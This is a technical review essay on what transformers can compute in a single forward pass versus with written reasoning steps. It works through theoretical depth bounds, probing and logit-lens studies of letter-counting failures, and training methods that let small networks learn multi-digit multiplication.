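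Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) show in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow a chain of k lookups with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, which is 3 layers for two lookups and 11 for a thousand. In each lookup, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that followed it. Once every position has the result of one lookup, the next layer can combine these results into two lookups, and the layer after that into four. A transformer of modest width also needs depth of this order, if a widely used conjecture about parallel computing is true. The transformers they trained on the task needed about the depth the theory predicts and learned a mechanism similar to the one in the proof.

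This result gives some reason to think a single pass could do two-hop recall, but the proof lets each layer apply any function to the vector at a position, which is more than a real MLP can do. The chain is again in the prompt, and when the facts are in the weights instead, the model must also look up the second fact in a later layer than the first.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove a bound on function composition for several layers by treating each attention layer as one round of messages. Their hard task for L layers is a sequence of functions that gets longer with L, so the bound does not rule out combining two facts in a deep network. The result is compatible with that of Sanford and colleagues, whose lookup task has a different structure.

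### What written steps add

The gain from a chain of thought depends on how its length grows with the input length n. If the number of written steps grows only like log n, there is little or no gain. Li and colleagues explain that a model writing T binary tokens could produce 2^T different texts, and a circuit can examine all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would actually produce. When T is log n, there are only n texts to examine. Under both of their precision assumptions, the model then stays within the same complexity class as a model that writes no steps.

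With a number of steps proportional to n, the model can write down the state of a simple machine that reads the input one symbol at a time, and update that state with each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that this is enough to recognise every *regular language*, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can detect. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These constructions use an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching positions and none to the rest, and a slightly modified normalisation.

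The corresponding result by Li and colleagues needs only constant precision. A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates, whatever the circuit's depth. Each token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two input bits, and the MLP combines them.

Depth still matters when a model writes out its steps. Peng and colleagues show that, for a long enough chain of functions, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). A deeper network could do some of these lookups in each pass.

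### A task that probably does need serial steps

By contrast, a single pass probably cannot evaluate large Boolean circuits in general. In this task, the prompt describes a circuit and gives its input bits, and the model has to state the output. The problem is *P-complete*, which means that if TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain all of P. Few theorists expect that. The difficulty comes from the circuit's depth, since Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that evaluates constant-depth circuits described in the prompt.

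Peng and colleagues give multi-digit multiplication as an example of circuit evaluation and suggest that the hardness of circuit evaluation helps explain why models multiply badly. That inference seems mistaken. In the general problem, the circuit is part of the input and can be arbitrarily deep, but multiplication needs only one fixed circuit for each number length, and that circuit can be shallow.

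Li and colleagues tested the contrast by training small transformers from scratch. Three of their tasks probably need serial steps: circuit evaluation, repeated squaring with remainders, and composing a sequence of permutations of five objects. On permutations, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five options, while models that wrote the intermediate permutations solved the task. Because a chain of thought also gives the model more training signal, the researchers trained control models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. Models that wrote out steps did better than the controls on all three tasks, by a large margin when the networks were shallow. On addition with remainders, which is in TC⁰, shallow control models did well up to moderate input lengths.

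### Fixed sizes and learned weights

These bounds concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve an excluded problem on short inputs. If a task's input size is fixed, a finite table can list every answer. Two four-digit numbers fit into 28 bits, so a circuit of depth three with at most about 268 million AND gates could compute every product. Therefore, no theorem about growing inputs can show that 3847 × 2916 is too hard for one pass, or that an 80-layer model can't evaluate a circuit with twenty gates in one pass.

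The theorems also differ in what they imply about training. An upper bound covers every setting of the weights, so it holds however the model is trained. A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) point out that their constructions don't imply that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively. Boman adds that a trained model's failure does not by itself prove that the architecture can't do the task.

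Multiplication is a clear example of the difference, because the transformer that learned it has just two layers but needed a special training method. Suitable weights also exist for letter counting, but ordinary text rarely states how many r's a token contains, and only experiments can show whether models learn each token's letter counts anyway.

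## Letter counting: information missing or information unused

With suitable weights, a network could count the r's in "strawberry" in one pass by adding up the letter counts of its tokens. A trained model that fails may lack information about the letters in its tokens, may not add up the counts, or may compute the sum but output something else. Researchers first blamed the tokenizer for hiding the letters. In 2026, some argued that models often represent the right count internally but fail to output it.

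### The tokenization explanation

Models learn a good deal of spelling from their training text, contrary to the popular explanation that they can't count letters because tokens hide them. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which found that their token embeddings, the input vectors for each token, were enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

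In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested how much the tokenizer matters, using a method that also works on commercial models. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. A tokenizer merges two to four of these letters into one token, unless separators such as quotation marks and commas give each letter its own token. Adding these separators raised the accuracy of immediate answers from 30.1% to 50.7% on strings of 10 to 20 letters, but only from 6.4% to 7.9% on strings of 30 to 40 letters.

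Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found less evidence that the tokenizer causes letter-counting errors. They asked GPT-4o and eight open-weight models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, and the other models between 27% and 61%. When they made the tokenizer split each word into single characters, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

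The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, a model that received every letter separately and had to answer immediately still made many mistakes. Hidden letters can't be the whole problem, because a model that receives all the letters still has to count them. Separating the letters might help, but few texts spell words this way, so the unfamiliar format could cancel the benefit.

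Xu and Ma have some evidence against that possibility. They split film reviews and other short texts into single characters and asked models whether the writer's opinion was positive or negative. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with normal text. They also take this result as evidence against the idea that models have seen too little character-level text to reason about characters. That conclusion seems too quick, because a review contains many clues and a model can classify it without reading every word correctly, whereas a single mistake makes a letter count wrong.

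They also tested a theoretical prediction that words with more distinct letters should be harder. They found no such effect in GPT-4o or Llama 3, but both models became less accurate as words grew beyond ten letters. According to Acharya and colleagues, word length and the size of the count also predicted errors on CharBench, a later benchmark.

Other studies from 2024 and 2025 looked for the cause in the network rather than the input. Acharya and colleagues cite the benchmark CUTE, on which models could spell their tokens but often failed to use this knowledge when manipulating text. They also cite a 2025 study which found that a token's initial vector only partly encodes the letters after the first, and that the middle and upper layers reconstruct the rest. If so, a model might recover a word's letters too late to count them in the same pass.

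### A count that a probe can find

In April 2026, Datta and colleagues looked for the letter count inside twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used two LLaMA, two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow requests. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among the counts 1, 2 and 3.

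The models' wrong answers show little sign of counting. The LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts regardless of the word, and the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time. These patterns probably explain why the paper found that Qwen and Gemma did worse on vowels than on consonants, while LLaMA stayed near chance on both. Vowels repeat within a word more often than most consonants, so a model that always answers "1" will be wrong about vowels more often, even if it reads them just as well.

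The researchers then trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer. On individual tokens, probes for Qwen2.5-3B identified the number of occurrences with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the vector can combine information from all the word's tokens, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. The probes could find the correct count even when the model then answered incorrectly.

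Datta and colleagues conclude that the models represent the count but don't use it. This is a *readout failure*, in which the right answer can be decoded from the internal vectors but does not reach the output. However, the probe scores are averages over letters, and some letters are much easier than others. The researchers included a count for a letter only if they could find 1,000 words with that count. For a rare letter such as q, the probe probably had to distinguish only between zero and one, so guessing would score 50%.

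### Do the last layers suppress the right answer?

To find where the count gets lost, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. At each layer they calculated

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer).

The gap grew mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads added 9, and the last layer's MLP added 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points and its attention only 0.2. The researchers call these components *negative circuits* and argue that they suppress a correct answer in favour of a simpler pattern, such as always answering "1".

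The gap is weak evidence of suppression because it can grow even when the correct answer's probability doesn't fall. Suppose the correct answer is 2, and a layer raises the probability of "1" from 10% to 40% while "2" stays at 10%. The gap grows by 30 points although the layer did not suppress "2". Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines rises in the wrong answer's probability with falls in the correct answer's.

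The choice of prompts makes this worse. The model answered all 100 or so incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive after the last layer. In earlier layers the lens usually gives digits little probability, which keeps the gap small. So the gap would grow late even in a network that had never computed the count. The late growth shows where the model's answer forms, but it doesn't show that earlier layers held the correct one.

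Activation patching gives more direct but limited evidence. Patching one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%. The same experiments found no head that specialises in carrying letter information from the word to the answer position, only small positive effects, below 5%, scattered over many layers. So the count may also weaken on the way to the last position, which would fit the lower accuracy of the probes there. The paper treats this as a secondary loss, but its evidence doesn't show which of the two problems matters more.

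The models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller ones. After instruction tuning, most models alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%. Datta and colleagues infer that the failure is structural and that scale does not remove it, but their data support this only up to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 82.4% in Xu and Ma's experiment, which suggests that larger or better-trained models do better, although GPT-4o could write some reasoning first.

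### Removing a late layer's contribution

If late components suppress a correct count, removing them should restore it. Venkatesh (May 2026) tested this on a different task in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears. Every "apple" is one token, so the model doesn't need to know any spelling.

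Three of five instruction-tuned models failed. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly. Even in the failing models, a linear probe could predict the number of repetitions almost perfectly from the vectors in most layers. Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after each attention and MLP part and traced the wrong answers to an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network.

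Removing the MLP's contribution gave different results in the two Llama models. In the 1B model, the answer for eight words changed from the correct 8 to 7, the answer for ten words remained 8, and the answer for twelve words changed from 8 to 16. In the 3B model, Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average from prompts that listed different words. The model then gave the following answers.

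| Words in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the MLP's output replaced | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

None of these is more than one away from the right number. Readout failure is therefore a plausible diagnosis for the 3B model, which also counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. It fits the 1B model poorly, because the lens showed 12 as that model's leading number just before the MLP took effect, for every list length reported between 8 and 15, and the MLP then replaced this wrong answer with another.

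The study is small, with only one prompt analysed per condition. Venkatesh used ten random seeds, but all ten runs were identical because the models always chose the most probable token. The probe was trained on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions of "apple". Each extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, and a model's vectors contain information about position. The probe may therefore have detected the length of the prompt, even if the model hadn't counted anything.

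In the lens results, digits became the leading tokens in all five models only after at least 75% of the layers. If the models that Datta and colleagues studied behave similarly, one would expect the gap they measured to rise late.

### How a word's length gives away the count

Letter-counting probes have a similar problem, since a longer word is more likely to contain a letter twice. Datta and colleagues did not run a control task, a standard check in which researchers give each word a random label and see whether the probe can learn it. As they argue, their probes can't have memorised the answers, because no test word appeared in training, but a probe can still use word length to guess the count for an unfamiliar word.

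Acharya and colleagues measured the effect in 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of eleven character tasks, they built simple predictors that had no access to the network and received only the word's length, the set of letters in it, and the letter in the question, if there was one. The accuracy of the best predictor is the *floor*. A probe's accuracy is evidence of a count inside the network only if it exceeds this floor.

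On the ordinary counting task, always giving the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time. Predicting from word length alone was right 43.9% of the time, and the best predictor reached 67.6%. A probe could do better using the vectors of only two of the 16 models.

The word "strawberry" shows why the floor is so high. It has ten letters but only eight different ones, so either one letter occurs three times or two letters occur twice. In a word with no repeats, every letter that occurs has a count of one. A probe that can find a word's length and its set of letters can therefore often predict the count, even if the network has never counted the r's.

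Balancing word lengths across the answers did not solve the problem. The number of repeats still predicted the count with 59.4% accuracy. The letter in the question predicted it with 46% accuracy, because about half of the questions whose answer was three asked about the letter e. Acharya and colleagues therefore allowed only words with exactly two repeats, as in "strawberry", and balanced the letters as well as the lengths, which lowered the floor to 40.4%.

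On this stricter task, probes beat the floor in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt contained three solved examples, and in all 16 when it contained none. So the vectors contain some information about the count that the shortcuts can't supply. But with three examples in the prompt, even the best model's probe picked the right answer out of three only about 66% of the time.

This doesn't directly refute the 80% that Datta and colleagues found at the word's last token. They trained a separate probe for each letter, while Acharya and colleagues used one probe for all letters and read the count at the answer position. Nobody has applied the stricter controls at the word's last token, so it is unclear how much of the 80% comes from shortcuts.

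### Where the spelling is stored

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether the letters themselves are missing. They put each word into a sentence containing no question about it, "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the vectors at the word's tokens. The probes decoded the word's first, last and most frequent letters above the floor in all 16 models.

About 70% of this signal was already in the token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. The share was 73% for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and just over half for the first letter. The total signal did not grow reliably with model size. Some of the signal may reflect knowledge about particular tokens, since a test word can end in the same token as a training word. For example, a probe that has learned that the token "berry" ends in y can identify the last letter of other words ending in that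 token without a general ability to read spelling.

When the prompt asked for the last or the most frequent letter, more information appeared at the answer position in the second half of the network, and this increase grew with model size. But about half of the signal for the stricter counting task was present even when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter without asking anything, and the effect of asking for a count did not grow significantly with model size.

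These results count against the strong form of the tokenization explanation, because even small models encode a good deal of information about the letters in common English words. But these probes tested only for the letter a word ends with, which is less information than the number of r's in each of its tokens.

### Why a decodable count may go unused

Acharya and colleagues found that probes were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers on the stricter counting task, both in the three smallest models and in the three largest. If this gap comes from models failing to use information they encode, that failure is a modest part of the problem on this task. The gap may overstate the failure, because the probes learned from hundreds of labelled words while the models saw three examples.

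A probe may also perform part of the computation that it appears to detect. Suppose the vector at the end of "strawberry" records one r for "str" and two for "berry" in separate directions. A probe can learn to add these counts and output 3, even though the network may never have added them. The probe's success would then show that the vector contains both counts, but the network would still need its own weights to add them.

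A network can finish counting the letters without the count affecting its answer. Each digit's score is the dot product of the final internal vector and that digit's fixed vector in the output matrix. If the network stores the count in directions perpendicular to the digits' vectors, changing the count doesn't change any of the scores. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2026 counting study by Garcia that found almost exactly this arrangement.

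The paper's own test suggests that the problem is less clear-cut. The test used only the part of the last layer's vector that can change the relative scores of the possible answers. Across the paper's tasks and models, this part typically contained just 7% of the squared differences between the average vectors for different answers. Yet probes trained on it alone did 12 percentage points better than probes trained on the same number of random directions, so a useful part of the information was available to the output matrix.

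Acharya and colleagues did not change any internal vectors, and they make no claim about what the network does with the information.

### Character counts that do reach the output

Language models can use some character counts in a single forward pass. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model must track how many characters have appeared since the last break, although its tokens differ in length. The researchers found internal vectors that represent this count and attention heads that compare it with the line width. They also changed these vectors to check that the model's predictions depended on them.

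The task differs from letter counting in ways that probably matter. A model can track line length using only the length of each token, whereas counting letters requires a separate number for each letter of the alphabet. Text with fixed-width lines is also common, so training rewards a model for predicting line breaks, while few texts state how many r's a word contains. Finally, a rough count is often enough to decide whether the next word fits on the line.

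Word length is a closer comparison, because the model has to state it as a number. Using probes, Acharya and colleagues found almost no information about a word's length at its own tokens beyond what its set of letters would predict. At the answer position, after a question and three examples, probe accuracy was on average 38 percentage points above the floor. In the three largest models, the models' own answers were only about 4 points less accurate than the probes. These models apparently gather information about length when the prompt requires it, and their answers reflect most of the information a probe can find.

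So a single pass can combine information about characters from several tokens and act on the result. Training is therefore a more likely cause of the letter-counting failure than network depth.

### What spelling the word out changes

When a model spells out "strawberry" and keeps a running count, each forward pass computes only a small step. To write "s", the model needs only the first letter of the word. In the next pass, it can use the "s" already in the text to determine that the second letter comes next. To update the count, it only checks whether one letter is an r and, if so, adds one to the last number it wrote. At the end, it copies the final count.

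When a model writes out the steps, no single forward pass has to add up letters from several tokens or turn a hidden count into a digit for the first time. This avoids all the suspected faults at once, so telling them apart requires conditions that remove only some of them.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to this. The model doesn't need to know any spelling when the letters are separated, or to add everything up in one pass when it can write out steps. When steps were allowed, Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to update a count after each letter. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy in counting a's over 1,000 strings for each range of lengths.

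| Letters in the string | Merged letters, immediate answer | Merged letters, written steps | Separate letters, immediate answer | Separate letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1 | 45.7 | 50.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 15.8 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

On strings of more than 20 letters, neither separating the letters nor writing out steps helped much by itself. Written steps even lowered accuracy when the tokenizer had merged the letters. With both changes, accuracy rose from 15.1% to 81.6% on strings of 20 to 30 letters. When the letters were merged, the model's errors on the longest strings were all undercounts, as one would expect if it missed some of the a's in a token such as "abaa".

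Zhang and colleagues say models fail without written steps because they have a fixed number of layers, while counting items one after another takes more steps as the string gets longer. But a network can also add in parallel, so this explains the failure only if models have learned to count one by one. Their results are equally consistent with a network that never learned to add up the letters.

Random strings probably exaggerate the spelling problem, because little in training teaches a model the letters of tokens such as "abaa". Ordinary words are easier. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o came close to 100% accuracy with a chain of thought and no separators between the letters. The other models also improved noticeably. Writing out steps can't supply spellings that are missing from the weights, so GPT-4o's weights must have contained the spellings of nearly all 500 words.

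GPT-4o scored its initial 82.4% on basic questions that left models free to explain their answers, so that score is not a strict no-CoT baseline. Xu and Ma noticed that some models did better this way than when told to give only a number. The gain from written steps is therefore probably larger than the difference between 82.4% and 100%.

Training Llama 3 on letter counting raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 70.4%. The training answers contained written reasoning, so the model may have learned to write better steps without improving at counting in a single pass. The gain is therefore not clear evidence that training repaired a readout failure.

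Models still make errors when they count in written steps. With separate letters and a running count, GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones. On strings of 80 to 100 letters, it was right 61.6% of the time for z and 51.9% for e. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters are harder to match because their vectors carry more meanings. Even with written steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from the same year, was right 91.4% of the time on long strings with commas between the letters, but 50.6% when the letters were merged into multi-letter tokens.

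For ordinary words, these gains are evidence against missing spelling information as the main cause of counting errors, at least in GPT-4o. They can't show whether a single pass fails to add up the letters or adds them up but fails to output the total, because writing out the steps solves either problem. The stricter probes suggest that it fails to add them up, because if the network had a finished count, a probe should find it much more often than 66% of the time.

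The models therefore most likely encode most of the letters but do not reliably combine them into a count in one pass, and readout failure is probably a smaller additional problem. This conclusion combines gains from written steps, measured in commercial models from 2024, with probes of open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. Acharya and colleagues tested neither written steps nor spelled-out words. A direct test would be to remove the late components from a model that fails at letter counting and ask it for an immediate answer. If readout failure is the main problem, that answer should be correct.

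## Multi-digit multiplication: a limit of the network or of its training

Researchers have run a kind of test on multiplication that is missing for letter counting. They identified something a failing network lacked, and when they changed the training to supply it, the network learned the task. But that network had only two layers and did nothing except multiply, and other changes to the training also work.

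### What each digit of a product depends on

Number the digits of both factors from the right, so that a_0 and b_0 are the units digits. The school method multiplies every digit of one factor by every digit of the other, and the partial product a_i·b_j belongs in column i + j. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* gives these formulas for column k:

s_k = sum of a_i·b_j over all i + j = k

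ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10

r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋

Here s_k is the sum of the partial products in column k, and r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to its right, which is zero for column 0. Their sum is the column total ĉ_k. The last digit of this total is the answer digit c_k, and the next carry, r_k, is the total divided by 10 and rounded down. The calculation for 1234 × 5678 is as follows.

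| Column k | Partial products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit c_k | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

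The digits from the bottom row upwards give 7,006,652.

The middle digits are the hardest. Column 3 contains four partial products, more than any other column, and its carry depends on six more from the columns to its right. The units digit depends only on 4 × 8. The leading digits depend in principle on every digit of both factors, but the low digits rarely affect them. Changing 1234 to 1233 lowers the product to 7,000,974, which changes all of the last four digits but none of the first three. A network can therefore get the leading digits mostly right by estimating, but not the middle ones.

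### Removing the written steps during training

The successful network learned through *implicit chain of thought* (ICoT), a training method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced the version that most later work uses. For 12 × 34, the training text at first contains the partial results 48 and 360 before the answer 408, with every number written lowest digit first. Once the network can write these steps, the researchers delete the first token of the steps and continue training. They repeat this until only the question and the answer are left.

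Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, after each deletion. They also occasionally removed a few more tokens than the schedule required, to give the network some practice at the next stage. In a test with seven-digit numbers, training worked less well when they deleted the steps from the end, or deleted 16 tokens per pass through the training data instead of 8.

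They applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, with 808,000 training examples for each size of number. The table gives the percentage of products with every digit correct.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ICoT | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Written steps kept | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

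With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer manage without any written steps.

A training failure is easily mistaken for a lack of layers, as could have happened with an earlier version of the method. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a network to reproduce the internal vectors of another network that wrote out its steps. On five-digit products, this raised the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium from 2% to 96%, but the 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached only 10%. About six months later, gradually removing the written steps during training brought the same 12-layer model to 95%.

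### How a two-layer network multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* applies ICoT to a much smaller network to let the researchers examine its mechanism. They chose four-digit numbers because this was the simplest case in which ordinary training failed and ICoT worked. The smallest network in which ICoT worked had two layers with four attention heads each.

Researchers trained a network from scratch on 80,800 products with the intermediate steps written out. For 1234 × 5678, these steps would be the partial products 9872, 86,380, 740,400 and 6,170,000, and running sums such as 96,252. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of the steps. Training converged after 13 passes, and the network answered all 1,000 test products correctly without the steps. An identical network trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of products right,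 even after 60 passes, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

To see which input digits affect which answer digits, the researchers first replaced one digit of the question at random and measured how much the score of each answer digit changed. In the ICoT network, the answer digits responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the ordinary network, the middle answer digits did not respond to some of theirs.

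They then trained a linear probe to read ĉ_k from the second layer, after the attention heads and before the MLP. This total is a good target because it determines both the answer digit and the next carry. The probe's errors were much smaller in the ICoT network.

The attention patterns suggest how this network computes the total. At each position, a first-layer head usually attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and the result stays in the vector at that position. When the network writes an answer digit, second-layer heads collect the results for that digit from several positions. The researchers describe this as caching and retrieving partial products.

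To compute the hundreds digit, c_2, of 1234 × 5678, the network's first layer combines 2 with 8 at the position of the 8, and 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 at the position of the 6. It combines the pairs needed for the carry, 3 with 8 and 4 with 7, at the position of the units digit that the network has already written. The second layer then attends to all three positions.

"Partial product" is a slightly loose term for what the heads store. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, which identifies the pair but isn't yet their product. A later non-linear step, presumably in an MLP, must compute the product, for example 21 from 3 and 7.

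The network also represents digits with a *Fourier code*, which describes a number by its position on several repeating waves. Six terms describe most of the variation in its digit vectors: a constant, a sine and a cosine that repeat every ten digits, a sine and a cosine that repeat every five, and a term that is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Plotted in three dimensions, the ten digits form a prism, with the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another. The code suits multiplication because a wave that repeats every ten has the same value at 66 as at 6, so a network that puts ĉ_k on such a wave gets the answer digit without a separate division. The ordinary network's digit vectors showed no obvious pattern.

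The six terms explain a median of 99% of the variance in the ICoT network's final vectors and 84% in its input vectors. They would explain a little over half of the variance even in random numbers, because there are only ten digits to fit. The paper also reports a perfect fit with all frequencies up to five, but this is uninformative because that many waves can reproduce any ten numbers.

### Where ordinary training gets stuck, and a repair

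The researchers tracked the error on each answer digit separately during ordinary training. The network learned c_0, c_1 and c_7 almost immediately, and c_2 later. It never learned c_3 to c_6, although the only remaining errors that training could correct were in these digits. The 12-layer network stopped at the same point. The researchers conclude that training reaches a *local optimum*, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error, although much better weights exist elsewhere.

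If the network fails because it never forms the column totals, then training it to form them should help. The researchers attached a linear regression to two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉ_k at every answer digit. The quantity that training minimises became

total loss = next-token loss + λ × mean squared error in ĉ_k,

where λ sets the weight of the added term. The training text contained no written steps. With this *auxiliary loss*, the two-layer network answered 99% of four-digit products correctly. It again learned the outer digits first, but then worked inwards and learned c_5 last. Its attention heads formed pairs of digits much as in the ICoT network. One head, however, attended to all the digits needed for an answer digit at once, so the two methods did not produce exactly the same mechanism.

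### What the repair establishes

The repair shows that two layers are enough for this version of the task, so ordinary training failed to find weights that would have worked. It is weaker evidence about what the training lacked.

The network saw no chain of thought in its training text, as the researchers say, but the column totals used in the auxiliary loss are also intermediate results. In the example, the answer alone gives the network only the digit c_3, which is 6, while the auxiliary loss also gives it the total, 66. Both ICoT and the auxiliary loss therefore expose the network to intermediate results. The paper reports no comparison with other auxiliary targets, such as single partial products. The network may have needed help connecting distant digits, as the researchers argue, or only more informative training targets of some kind.

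The network writes the answer digits lowest first, in separate passes, and each written digit also gives information about the next carry. Suppose the network has just written the tens digit, 5. The partial products in that column add up to 52, and the carry from the units column is at most 8, so ĉ_1 lies between 52 and 60. Only 55 ends in 5, so the next carry must be 5. The network can work this out without a record of the earlier carry. In later columns, the incoming carry can be larger than 9, so several possible totals, spaced 10 apart, end in the written digit, but a rough estimate of the total is enough to choose between them. Nobody has shown that the trained network uses this shortcut, but because it is available, the network's success doesn't show that two layers could produce a middle digit in a single pass without the lower digits already written.

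The 1% score for ordinary training also depends on the set-up. GPT-2 Small reached 29% on four-digit products without written steps, but it had more layers, ten times as many training examples and earlier training on ordinary text. Deng and colleagues also list results for MathGLM, a model family built for arithmetic, whose two-billion-parameter version correctly answered 95% of four-digit and 90% of five-digit products directly. Ordinary training can evidently learn the middle digits at a sufficient scale, though it needs far more resources than a two-layer network with the right training targets.

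### Digit order, depth and easy examples

A network can also learn to multiply from questions and final answers alone if enough of the questions are easy. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to multiply two five-digit numbers. An unmodified one-layer network got none of the products right. They then tried writing the answer lowest digit first, adding layers, and including more easy examples, in which the multiplier has at most one nonzero digit, as in 57257 × 00002.

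| Changes to the one-layer network | Products correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Lowest digit first | 0.0 |
| More easy examples | 0.0 |
| More layers | 1.6 |
| More layers, lowest digit first | 8.7 |
| More layers, more easy examples | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

These results agree with the failure of the 12-layer network described above, which also wrote its answers lowest digit first but had no extra easy examples. They also suggest that easy examples help because a multiplier with only one non-zero digit produces a single partial product in each column, so the network can learn digit products and carries before it has to add several products. Qiu and colleagues found that a network trained only on hard products did badly even on easy ones, which suggests it had not learned these basic operations.

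This only slightly weakens the claim that networks need intermediate results as training targets. The answer to 57257 × 2 is one line of a longer written multiplication, so the easy examples train the network on partial results as answers to separate questions. The network has to learn how to combine them.

The one-layer network failed on the same digits as the two-layer one. With the answer written lowest digit first, it got the units digit right every time and the leading digit 99.5% of the time, but each of the five middle digits only 10% to 12% of the time, about as good as guessing. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that large language models also struggle notably with the middle digits, and attributes this to pattern-matching in place of an arithmetic algorithm. The small networks' results suggest another possible reason, since a network would learn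 the middle digits last even if it were on the way to a correct algorithm.

The order of the digits changes how many layers a network needs. Qiu and colleagues report these accuracies on five-digit products:

| Layers | Leading digit first (%) | Lowest digit first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 97.4 |
| 8 | 64.9 | 99.6 |
| 12 | 79.1 | 99.9 |

A four-layer network that wrote the lowest digit first did better than a twelve-layer network that wrote the leading digit first. To write the leading digit first, a network needs carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

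A July 2026 follow-up, *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues), seems to contradict the earlier results. It reports 79.1% with more layers alone, compared with 1.6% in the first paper, and 99.9% with more layers and the lowest digit first, compared with 8.7%. Its comparison does not mention easy examples, so a reader might conclude that they are unnecessary.

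That conclusion is probably wrong. The two new figures are identical to the 12-layer results in the first paper's comparison of depths. That comparison probably included easy examples, because its 8-layer figure of 64.9% matches the first paper's result for more layers combined with more easy examples. If so, the networks in the follow-up were also trained on easy examples, although the follow-up describes only randomly drawn digits. Longer training, with 5,000 batches instead of 2,000, is another possible explanation.

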